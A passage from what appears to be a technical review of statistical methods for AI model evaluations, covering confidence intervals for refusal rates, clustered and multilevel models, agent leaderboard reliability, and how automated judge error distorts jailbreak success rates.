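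4. Resample the combinations according to their weights and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

An evaluator can also ignore the pairing and subtract draws from the two models' separate Beta posteriors, which Bowyer and colleagues consider a reasonable and simpler substitute. For A and B, this gives a probability of about 95% that A has the higher true refusal rate. This roughly corresponds to a one-sided p-value of 0.05, so it does not imply significance at the 5% level by the p-values above, which count a lead in either direction.

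| Method | 95% interval for the 6-point gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Paired normal approximation | −0.1 to 12.1 points | 0.05 |
| Newcombe, paired version | −0.3 to 13.2 points | |
| Bonett-Price | −0.7 to 12.4 points | |
| McNemar, exact | | 0.11 |
| McNemar, mid-p | | 0.07 |
| Paired normal approximation, clustered by scenario | −5.5 to 17.5 points | 0.30 |

The Bonett-Price interval adds one imaginary disagreement in each direction, which here gives 9 and 3 disagreements out of 102 items, and then applies the paired normal formula.

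Every method in the table except the one in the last row assumes that the 100 requests are independent, and this assumption matters more than the choice of method. If it fails, an exact test on the requests is no longer exact. When the results are counted by scenario instead, A leads two to one, and the exact test gives a p-value of 1. Even a lead of three to none would give a p-value of 0.25.

### The prior behind the simulations

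In the main simulations, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the prior for their Bayesian intervals. This match guarantees correct average coverage, because each credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability for its data set, and averaging over all data sets leaves 95%. The good coverage therefore confirms that the code works, but it can't show how the method would do on a suite whose true rate comes from a different distribution. The clustered and paired simulations have the same weakness, because the Bayesian model there uses the same distributions that generated the spread between clusters and the correlation between models.

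The evidence against the normal interval doesn't depend on this match, because Wilson's interval uses no prior and did about as well as the Bayesian one in the same simulations. Drawing the true rates uniformly probably also made the normal interval look better than it should, because only a tenth of those rates lie within five points of 0% or 100%, where many safety scores are.

Bowyer and colleagues tested for the problem in an appendix by keeping the uniform prior in the analysis but drawing the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals for a single score were too wide on small suites, but the excess shrank quickly as items were added. In the clustered setting, the Bayesian model's coverage stayed close to the stated level. In comparisons of two models, Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal interval.

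They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 data sets for each, and got much the same results. These checks are closer to what a frequentist would ask for, although the clustered version still drew the parameter for how much clusters differ from the distribution that the Bayesian model assumes. For paired models, they fixed the true gap at 0, 3 or 8 points. The Bayesian method did better when there was a gap, but when the models were equally good, its coverage was very similar to that of the paired normal interval. A false alarm means finding a difference between equally good models, so these checks give little reason to expect fewer false alarms from the Bayesian method.

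If both models' rates have independent uniform priors, the expected gap between them is 33 points, which is implausible for two successive releases from one developer. With 100 items the data largely override this assumption, but with ten they may not. Bowyer and colleagues defend uninformative priors by arguing that the results alone should determine the error bars. An informative prior can narrow the error bars, but it is difficult to justify and can bias the answer.

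Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, take the opposite approach and build the prior information from other models. They ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions, then used the success rates to calculate where a new model probably ranks among the six. The most likely position had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but below 50% with ten or fewer. They tested five real models whose true positions are unknown, so the experiment doesn't show whether positions given a 65% probability are correct 65% of the time. The method also assumes that the questions are independent given the model's ability, which would be false for rewordings of one scenario.

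### Coverage at one true rate

A developer with a single model may not care about average coverage over many possible rates. Its model has one true refusal rate on the item population, and the developer wants an interval with good coverage at that rate. Statisticians have long studied coverage at a fixed rate, and their calculations need no prior.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the Wald interval's exact coverage at thousands of fixed rates. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% if the true failure rate is 10.6%, but 91.1% if it is 10.7%. Coverage jumps like this because failures come in whole numbers. Observing six failures gives an interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes 10.6% but not 10.7%. Six failures occur about 4% of the time at either rate, so coverage drops by about four points as the true rate passes 10.65%.

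Adding items does not reliably fix this. At a true failure rate of 0.5%, coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then falls to 79.2% at 592. With one failure in 591 trials, the interval's upper limit just reaches 0.5%, and with one failure in 592 it falls just short. A safety suite of several hundred items with a failure rate under 1% is therefore still a small sample for the normal interval. Bowyer and colleagues use "few hundred" in their title but explicitly decline to name a number of items above which that interval becomes safe.

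Textbooks often permit the Wald interval when the expected numbers of passes and failures are both at least five. Brown and colleagues showed that coverage under this rule can be as low as 87.5%, even in the limit of very large samples. Requiring ten of each raises that figure only to 92.6%. Some of the textbooks suggest applying the rule to the observed counts, in which case Model B's ten failures would satisfy either version.

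They recommend Wilson's interval for 40 trials or fewer, or a Bayesian interval with the *Jeffreys prior*, which adds half a pass and half a failure instead of one of each. Above 40 they prefer the *Agresti-Coull interval* for its simplicity. It adds two passes and two failures and uses the Wald formula, which for model A gives 89.7% to 98.7%. The better coverage of these methods doesn't always require longer intervals. In *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are on average shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

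None of these methods has exactly 95% coverage at every rate. With 11 items and a true rate of 95%, Wilson's interval excludes the true rate whenever the model fails two or more items, so its coverage is just under 90%. At model A's 96% with 100 items, Wilson and the uniform-prior Beta interval both have 93.6% coverage, three points better than Wald. The objection to the Wald interval therefore holds for a user who wants coverage at one fixed rate, and it is strongest when that rate is near 100%. The Bayesian interval has no special advantage by this criterion. A user who wants at least 95% coverage at every rate needs Clopper-Pearson and must accept a wider interval.

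### Replies and later practice

Arawjo's paper contains the most direct test of the Bayesian paired method so far. It compares methods for suites of 15 to 100 items on simulated data with fixed pass rates from 2% to 98%, including cases where nearly all the disagreements favour one model. It also draws small samples from large sets of real results and treats the full set's average as the true value. For paired differences, the Bonett-Price interval had better worst-case coverage than the method of Bowyer and colleagues and controlled false positives better. Its coverage never fell below 90%. An older interval by May and Johnson was narrower and did well on average, but its coverage was only 80% in the worst condition, so Arawjo rejected it. With 300 simulated data sets per condition, a measured coverage near 95% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between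 worst cases could be noise.

Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates above about 125 items, which contradicts the claim by Bowyer and colleagues that their methods do no worse than the normal interval on large suites. A plausible reason is that they draw the 10,000 combinations from the prior, which is spread over all possible rates, so fewer of them lie near the rates that fit the data as the suite grows. By a rough calculation, fewer than a hundred would carry most of the weight in the two-model example. If this is the cause, more draws or a better sampling method would fix it, and the deterioration is a problem with the published code more than with the Bayesian model.

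For a single pass-or-fail score, Arawjo found that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals performed best and chose Wilson to keep to frequentist methods. For p-values, Arawjo recommends McNemar's mid-p test. Anglin, who simulated samples of 10 to 250 at fixed true rates, likewise found the Wald interval and the ordinary percentile bootstrap least accurate. Anglin also evaluates intervals for clustered data that adjust for both the effective sample size and the small number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made frequentist method for the clustered setting.

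Wilson's interval has become common in evaluations of language models. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses it for the share of agent tasks with a given fault, because the groups of tasks are small and many of the rates are close to zero. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) uses it for a single written scenario, with 30 runs per condition. When all 30 runs in a cell agree, the interval is 88.6% to 100%. According to the paper, its intervals support no conclusion about other scenarios.

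Better small-sample formulas do not account for clustering. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, computed both Wilson intervals and intervals from resampling whole groups of trials that shared a prompt and a game. The resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for all models pooled. By comparison, replacing Wald with Wilson widens the interval for model A by 8%.

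## The multilevel view: modelling items, clusters and models together

An analyst using the clustered formula first computes an average, then corrects its standard error. A *multilevel model*, also called a hierarchical or mixed model, is a regression that predicts each pass or failure, with separate terms for the language model, the item and the cluster. The regression includes the similarity between rewordings of one scenario, and the analyst estimates its size along with the other terms.

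A multilevel model suits evaluation data because the data are grouped in several ways. Each request belongs to a scenario and each scenario to a policy area, several language models answer each request, and each model may answer it more than once. Miller's clustered formula allows for one of these groupings and gives one standard error for one average. A multilevel regression can include all the groupings, give an estimate for each policy area, and show how much of the variation comes from each source. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian multilevel model reached its stated coverage on small clustered suites, though it may have been helped by having the same structure as the simulated data.

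### A regression for passes and failures

Let *p*ₘᵢ be the probability that language model *m* passes item *i*, which belongs to cluster *k*. A simple multilevel model for a refusal suite is

log( *p*ₘᵢ / (1 − *p*ₘᵢ) ) = μ + θₘ + *u*ᵢ + *v*ₖ + *w*ₘₖ.

The left side is the *log-odds* of a pass, which is 0 for a probability of 50%, 2.2 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the regression never predicts a refusal rate above 100%. On the right, μ is the overall level and θₘ is how much safer model *m* is than average. The term *u*ᵢ is positive for an item that is easy to refuse, and *v*ₖ is positive for an easy scenario. The last term, *w*ₘₖ, is positive if model *m* does better on scenario *k* than its general safety and the scenario's ease would predict.

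With 100 items and 20 scenarios, there are too many of these terms to estimate each one freely. The regression instead treats the *u*, *v* and *w* terms as draws from three bell curves centred on zero, and the analyst estimates the variance of each curve. Two wordings of one scenario share the same *v* and *w*, which is why a model tends to pass or fail both. On the log-odds scale, their intraclass correlation is

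( σ²(cluster) + σ²(model × cluster) ) / ( σ²(cluster) + σ²(model × cluster) + σ²(item) + π²/3 ),

where π²/3, or about 3.3, is the variance due to chance in a single reply.

In a comparison of two models, *w* is the most important term. Without it, the odds that only A passes an item, rather than only B, are e^(θ_A − θ_B) for every item, because the item and scenario terms affect both models equally and cancel. The regression then treats the discordant items as independent flips of the same coin. In the two-model example, these items split eight to two, so the estimated difference in log-odds is log 4, or 1.4, with a standard error of √(1/8 + 1/2), or 0.8. The p-value is 0.08, between those of the two versions of McNemar's test. Eight of the ten disagreements come from two scenarios, and only *w* accounts for this, since the scenario term cancels.

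### Partial pooling

Policy areas often have very different numbers of items. An analyst could report each area's own score, which is noisy for small areas, or give every area the overall score, which hides real differences. A multilevel model gives a weighted average of the two, which statisticians call *partial pooling* or shrinkage. If the true rates of the areas have a standard deviation of σ, and an area's own score has a standard error of *e*, the weight on the area's own score is

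σ² / (σ² + *e*²),

and the overall score gets the rest.

Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests overall, and its true refusal rates across policy areas have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. It refused 70% of requests in each of three areas of different sizes. The table uses percentage points for simplicity and bases standard errors on the overall rate. A logistic regression makes the same kind of adjustment in log-odds.

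| Requests in the area | Standard error of the area's own score | Weight on its own score | Estimate after pooling | Standard error after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 0.22 | 85.7% | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 0.58 | 78.4% | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 0.85 | 73.1% | 2.0 points |

Three failures in ten requests are weak evidence that an area is 20 points worse than the rest. About 7% of areas with ten requests would score 70% or lower even if their true rate were 90%, so the model moves the estimate for the smallest area most of the way back to the overall rate.

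Partial pooling reduces the average error across all areas. But a safety team may be looking for the one area that differs from the others, and if the 70% is real, pooling hides most of that difference until the team adds more items. Assuming that area effects follow a normal distribution makes an outlier like Fable 5.1's result on illegal substances improbable.

### The NIST analysis

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied multilevel models to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, published the work in February 2026 as *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3). The report's regressions are generalized linear mixed models, as is the logistic regression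 above.

NIST's own summary, *New Report*, compares three ways of computing 95% intervals for accuracy on the wider population of questions, rather than on the benchmark's own questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the plain standard error gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs per question without a regression gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. The accuracy estimates were similar.

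Repeated runs explain the first reduction in interval width, as in Miller's analysis. The second depends on the mixed model's additional assumptions about the data. Keller and colleagues report that the mixed model gave correct estimates in simulations, and NIST adds the condition that the regression be well specified. If it isn't, the narrower interval may be overconfident. The result also shows that a multilevel model can narrow the error bars when its assumptions add information. It can widen them when it accounts for clusters that the analyst had ignored.

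The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, as Miller does with item choice and reply noise. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In Penguins in a Table, which has word problems about small tables of data, the models answered each question more consistently, but their performance varied more between questions. Formal Fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid, showed the reverse. To get a more precise score, an evaluator would therefore gain more from adding questions in the first task and from repeating runs in the second.

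The estimated item difficulties can help in judging the benchmark's quality. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Typical difficulty was nearly the same for questions labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level, and it varied most among the undergraduate ones. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Such estimates can also point to faulty questions, which neither an exact test nor a clustered standard error would reveal.

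### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present HiBayES, a framework and software package from UK AISI for fitting multilevel models with Bayesian methods. They recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, which they expect to become more common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

Luettgau and colleagues first estimate the performance of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their regression gives 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). The Wald intervals for the same data are practically the same, at 44% to 50% and 83% to 85%, because partial pooling makes almost no difference with thousands of questions. Luettgau and colleagues warn that the plain standard errors could mislead because they are much narrower than the credible intervals,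 but this compares bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which are wider whatever the method.

The two approaches differ more on the overall score. Pooling all 8,025 answers gives 78%, which mostly reflects reasoning because that domain has more questions. The regression puts the overall score midway between the domains. Averaging the two domain scores gives a similar result, 66%, so weighting the domains equally doesn't require a regression. Luettgau and colleagues accept that averaging by domain would reduce the imbalance but doubt that it would yield a reliable standard error.

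The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of 1,000 coding questions, the intervals are 34% to 40% for Claude and 47% to 53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, which has 3,270 yes-or-no reading questions, they are 75% to 78% and 80% to 83%. GPT-4o was also ahead on both in ordinary *t*-tests. The regression has terms for models, domains and benchmarks but none for individual questions, so it treats the two models' answers to the same question as unrelated and loses the precision that a paired comparison would add. It also has no term for the passages that group questions in RACE-H.

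Luettgau and colleagues compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. They conclude that the models differ if the intervals are separate, that the result is inconclusive if the intervals partly overlap, and that the models perform equivalently if one interval lies entirely within the other. Treating partial overlap as inconclusive is too cautious. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, warn that two overlapping 95% intervals don't rule out a significant difference, and recommend an interval for the difference itself.

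The equivalence rule is a more serious problem. Suppose a third model refuses nine of ten requests. With a uniform prior, its 95% credible interval runs from 59% to 98% and contains the whole interval for model B, from about 82% to 94%. Under the rule, the two models would count as equivalent, based on only ten requests from the third model. Testing fewer items makes this outcome more likely because it widens the interval. An analyst can avoid the problem by using a Bayesian regression to calculate the probability that the true gap is smaller than, say, two points.

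In the third example, an agent evaluation, four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with about ten repeats per task and several levels of reasoning effort, giving 11,650 results. On most tasks, a model either always passed or always failed. A *beta-binomial* regression, in which each task has its own success rate, predicted the data better than an ordinary binomial one. More reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o3-mini at every level of difficulty and helped o1 except on hard tasks. To confirm that effort matters, Luettgau and colleagues compared the beta-binomial regression with one that omitted effort, which fitted worse. But the regression without effort was also an ordinary binomial one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning effort from the improvement due to the beta-binomial form.

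### Rankings of agents

An agent's score depends on its *scaffold* as well as on the language model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, keeps track of the task and turns the model's output into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used multilevel models to find out whether a leaderboard ranks the models or the combinations of model and scaffold. Their main data are 29,923 attempts at tasks from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. (They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.)

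Their regression for each benchmark has terms for tasks, models and scaffolds, and for each pair of these. From its variances they compute a *reliability* coefficient, which comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement that deals with how far test scores depend on the particular questions and examiners. With *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds, the reliability of a ranking of models is

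σ²(model) / ( σ²(model) + σ²(task × model)/*t* + σ²(model × scaffold)/*s* + σ²(residual)/(*t* × *s*) ).

The numerator is the variance of the lasting differences between models. The other terms in the denominator are errors that can change the models' ranking. A model may do unusually well on the benchmark's tasks or suit the evaluators' scaffolds. The residual covers chance in the single attempt. A scaffold that helps all models equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

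Adding tasks reduces every error term except the model × scaffold interaction. Suppose σ²(model), σ²(task × model) and σ²(model × scaffold) are each 1 and the residual variance is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the reliability is 0.64. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.67, whereas testing the same 50 tasks with four scaffolds would raise it to 0.78.

Hardy and colleagues found much the same in the real data. Across the nine benchmarks, the reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise it by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark with 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. When fixed combinations of model and scaffold were ranked instead, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994. These values are higher because a good match between model and scaffold counts as part of what this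 ranking should measure.

The reliability coefficient *R* is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. If the true differences and the errors are both normally distributed, the ranking puts two randomly chosen models in the right order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(√*R*)/π.

| What the leaderboard ranks | Reliability | Probability of ordering a random pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model-and-scaffold systems, one benchmark | 0.935 to 0.994 | 92% to 98% |
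| Models, one benchmark | 0.148 to 0.841 | 63% to 87% |
| Models, one benchmark, estimated from all nine together | 0.44 | 73% |
| Models, nine benchmarks with the same total number of tasks | 0.75 | 83% |

The last two rows come from a joint regression on all nine benchmarks. Spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks helps because a model's advantage on any single benchmark averages out. Hardy and colleagues estimate that 14 tasks per benchmark, costing about $8,100, would give a reliability of 0.71. The full set of evaluations costs more than $47,000.

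They also checked the joint ranking against four benchmarks left out of the regression. Its average agreement with them, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. Three of the four checks used only six or seven models, and their intervals are wide. For many pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking, the joint regression also gives either order a probability near one half.

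NIST, Luettgau and colleagues, and Hardy and colleagues all studied capability benchmarks. A safety suite could have larger or smaller variances, and the match between a model and its scaffold may matter less for refusing a typed request than for completing a long task. Reliability also depends on how much the tested models differ, so a suite could measure every model precisely and still have low reliability if all of them were almost equally safe.

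### Few groups and the choice of prior

The amount of pooling depends on σ, which the analyst must estimate from the groups. In the policy-area example, the estimate for the area with ten requests would be 89.1% if σ were 2 points instead of 5, and 79.5% if it were 10 points. Three or four areas provide little information about σ, so its estimate depends largely on the Bayesian prior. In the two-model example, only three scenarios show any difference between A and B, which gives equally little information about σ(model × cluster).

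The coding and reasoning example in *HiBayES* has only two domains. Its prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between domains is below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 points for scores near 50%. The observed gap was 37 points, and with thousands of questions, the data outweighed the prior. By a rough calculation, if the same percentages had come from 20 questions per domain, these priors would have reduced the estimated gap to less than 2 points. Luettgau and colleagues most recommend the method for close to that amount of data.

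Longjohn and colleagues unintentionally illustrate the problem in a simulation meant to show the value of prior knowledge. Two invented models take three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Model B is truly better on the smallest test, where it gets 115 right to A's 100, and the models tie on the others. The bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −5.9 to 1.0 points, which includes zero. A Bayesian multilevel model gives −2.1 to −0.3, which correctly excludes zero. But its priors carry about as much weight as 4,000 answers per test and are centred on 50% for A and 52.5% for B, so they already favour B. With equally strong priors centred on 50% for both models, the interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.8 and include zero.

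Luettgau and colleagues answer the general objection to priors by arguing that a prior is at least explicit, so other researchers can criticise it. They recommend using mildly informative priors and checking, before fitting the model, what results those priors imply. They also argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, since evaluators usually know roughly how hard a test is. Hardy and colleagues use priors that restrain the variances because sparse data otherwise make the estimates unstable, especially near 0% and 100%. They also test how sensitive their results are to the choice of prior. For a comparison of two released models, the most useful check would be to refit the regression with a wider and a narrower prior on σ and publish both intervals.

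Hardy and colleagues had little data on scaffolds, since each of their nine benchmarks used only two or three. On USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, 13 models and two scaffolds produced 14 combinations, so only one model was run with both. The interval for how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models reflects this kind of uncertainty. On Online-Mind2Web, it runs from 0.004 to 0.577, where 1 means perfect agreement. The broad finding that scaffolds matter is more certain than the value for any one benchmark.

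### Wrong regressions

A multilevel model gives the wrong interval if it omits an important source of variation, as in the two-model example without the *w* term. The interval can also be wrong if the effects don't follow a bell curve. In a refusal suite, a model may refuse nearly every scenario and fail completely on two, a pattern that a single bell curve fits badly.

Defenders of the approach respond that its assumptions can be checked. NIST notes that mixed models provide some ways to do this, and one example is the comparison of fit on GAIA, where the beta-binomial regression fit better. The clustered formula also relies on assumptions, but its output does not show when they fail. However, checking fit requires data, and a suite with a dozen failures may not provide enough to distinguish a good regression from a bad one.

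Analysts can also account for several levels of grouping without fitting a regression. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for evaluating agents that operate computer applications. For each application, the analyst resamples scenarios, then the settings within each scenario, then the repeated runs. This method doesn't assume normal distributions or require priors, but it can't represent kinds of scenario that are missing from the suite.

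*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and favours Bayesian multilevel models over the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters. On an agent benchmark, the multilevel models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the bootstrap's. But a tight prior can keep an estimate stable when it is wrong, so this stability doesn't establish accuracy. A stronger test would check the intervals' coverage on simulated data that violate the regression's assumptions.

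### Reading log-odds

The regression without *w* puts models A and B 1.4 apart in log-odds, so A's odds of refusing a given request are four times B's. Their overall refusal rates of 96% and 90% correspond to odds of 24 and 9, a ratio of only 2.7. The ratios differ because the first compares the models on the same request, while the second pools requests of mixed difficulty. Both describe the same 6-point gap, but a reader who sees "four times the odds" could easily imagine a much larger one.

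To convert log-odds back to percentages, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over the whole range of item difficulty rather than insert the average log-odds into the formula. A model with log-odds of 3 on a typical item refuses that item 95% of the time. If item difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its refusal rate over all items is about 87%, because hard items lower the rate more than easy ones can raise it. Repeating this calculation for many plausible values of the regression's terms gives an interval for the gap in percentage points.

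Developers who set a threshold, such as a minimum refusal rate of 95%, need a model's actual percentage, not just its rank. Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of their rankings on the log-odds scale. The reliability of the scores themselves, which they estimated on the original scale, was substantially lower on all the benchmarks.

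## The view that sampling error is the smaller problem

The large-sample, small-sample and multilevel views take the item scores as given, but some researchers doubt that the scores are accurate. If a judge wrongly marks one safe reply in twenty as unsafe, a safe model's measured unsafe rate will be about five percentage points too high. Going from 100 items to 10,000 narrows the confidence interval around that rate but does not correct the error.

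### Errors at each stage of a safety test

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) make the broadest case for this view in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. They examine three stages of a test: choosing harmful prompts, running an attack (a technique for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse), and judging the replies.

The first stage includes ordinary sampling error. Most public sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often use only 40 to 159 of them without documenting how they chose. The prompts are also short, repetitive and mostly in English, so they may not represent real misuse. A defence can look stronger than it is if its developers trained it on similar prompts.

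In the second stage, small software details can affect the results. Beyer and colleagues ran one automated attack on 100 prompts from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Mishandling a single invisible whitespace token cut the attack's success rate from 91% to 63%. Against another model, five reasonable set-ups gave success rates from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system prompt reduced the rate to 47%. With 100 prompts, the unpaired standard error of the difference between two set-ups is about 6 points, so the 28-point drop is clearly larger than sampling error, but an 8-point gap between two ways of formatting the chat could be due to chance.

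For the third stage, Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million replies, from ten attacks on 25 models. The judges' success rates differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and up to 24 points for some models. Both judges scored the same replies, so the sampling of items can't explain these differences. One judge defines success more strictly, which would have little effect on rankings if the gap between the judges were the same for every model, but the gap varied. The comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

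Judge error can also reverse the result of a significance test. OpenAI researchers compared its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful prompts. Reading the numbers off a chart, Beyer and colleagues estimate that an automated judge passed o1 on 274 prompts and Claude on 247, which gives a p-value of 0.004. With human labels, the pass rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, and the p-value was 0.38. The judge understated Claude's safety by 11 points and o1's by only 4.5. Both tests are unpaired, but a paired test of a 2-point gap, or about six prompts, would be significant only if o1 did better on practically all the prompts where the two models' results differed. Beyer and colleagues still consider OpenAI's overall findings sound, because larger internal tests support them.

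Their guidelines ask researchers to:

- use larger prompt sets, and keep small predefined subsets for development;
- document details such as chat formatting and numerical precision;
- compare attacks at equal cost or equal success;
- sample several replies under realistic settings;
- report how often a defence refuses harmless requests;
- use more than one judge and check some verdicts by hand.

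They suggest checking about 100 examples. That many would expose a badly broken judge but would not measure a small error rate precisely. If a judge misread 5 of 100 safe replies, the Wilson interval for its false-positive rate would run from 2% to 11%.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view. On this view, small prompt sets make research faster and cheaper, and 50 prompts are enough to demonstrate a large effect. Judges are imperfect but improving, and no other method is practical at scale. Image generation advanced rapidly despite flawed metrics, and studying models' internal workings might be a better use of effort than refining input-output tests. The first argument is sound for a new attack that breaks most models, but it doesn't help a developer whose two latest models are a point or two apart. The image generation example concerns progress over years, which gives later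 work time to correct mistakes. A release decision may not allow that time.

### The arithmetic of judge error

Let *p* now be the true share of unsafe replies. A judge's *sensitivity*, *s*, is the share of unsafe replies that it marks as unsafe. Its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of safe replies that it wrongly marks as unsafe. On average, the measured unsafe rate is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

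The table applies this formula to a judge that catches 90% of unsafe replies.

| True unsafe rate | Measured rate if *f* = 5% | Share of flagged replies truly unsafe | Measured rate if *f* = 1% | Share of flagged replies truly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 8% | 1.4% | 31% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% | 18.8% | 96% |

When nearly all replies are safe, false positives make up most of the measured rate, because the judge has so many safe replies to misclassify. As the true unsafe rate rises, the unsafe replies the judge misses eventually outnumber the false positives. With *f* = 1%, the measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 9% and too low when it is above.

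A judge's random errors add to the scatter of the item scores, so the ordinary standard error includes their effect. But a general tendency to misread safe replies as unsafe raises the expected score of every safe item, and the scatter doesn't reveal the resulting rise in the average. With a true rate of 2% and *f* = 5%, the normal interval would typically run from 1.8% to 11.6% with 100 items, which includes the true rate, but from 6.2% to 7.2% with 10,000 items, which excludes it.

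*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in simulations with 1,000 test items. The simulated judge wrongly accepted 30% of incorrect answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. The uncorrected 95% interval almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few accuracy values where the two kinds of error cancelled.

False positives also accumulate when an attack makes repeated attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags any one of them. With a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, a model that gave 100 safe replies to a request would have a 63% chance of having at least one flagged. Beyer and colleagues therefore want researchers to report such attacks separately from those with a single attempt.

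### How often judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured the accuracy of judges on replies to attacks. The researchers tested four open models on 100 HarmBench requests, using five attack methods that ranged from repeating the request to automated searches. An initial judge screened the replies, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They rated each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. Instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count, because the ratings measured willingness to comply. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves. Hired labellers, who had to pass a ten-question quiz, labelled another 4,272, and a check of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on which replies were harmful.

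According to the human labels, only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) were harmful. (The paper prints 78%, which doesn't match its own counts.) The researchers then ran four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful and half harmless. The judges' average accuracy, given as 53% in one place in the paper and 57% in another, was little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied with the attack, the kind of harm and the model under test. One judge was right on 45% of a small Llama model's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for calling a reply harmful did not solve the problem, and judges that agreed with one another were often all wrong.

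The title overstates how bad judges are on a whole suite, because the study left out every reply that the first judge marked as safe, including the many obvious refusals. In the table above, the judge with *f* = 5% is right on 95% of all replies when the true unsafe rate is 2%, yet 73% of the replies it flags are safe. A judge can therefore agree with people on most replies even when many of its flags are false alarms. Because the study labelled only flagged replies, it also can't show how many harmful replies the first judge missed.

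To make evaluations more reliable, the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled most accurately. They call this set ReliableBench, and the judges' average accuracy on it was 70%. The researchers chose the requests using the same labels they used to measure the improvement, so accuracy on new replies would probably be lower. Removing requests that are hard to judge also changes what the score measures, since it may remove subtle harms first.

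Estimates of judge accuracy depend heavily on which replies people label. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation FAR.AI, found that automated grading agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 replies. The grading missed 23.6% of the harmful replies and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two judges agreed with people on 103 and 102 of 132 replies, or about 78%, but the researchers had deliberately included more replies on which judges disagreed.

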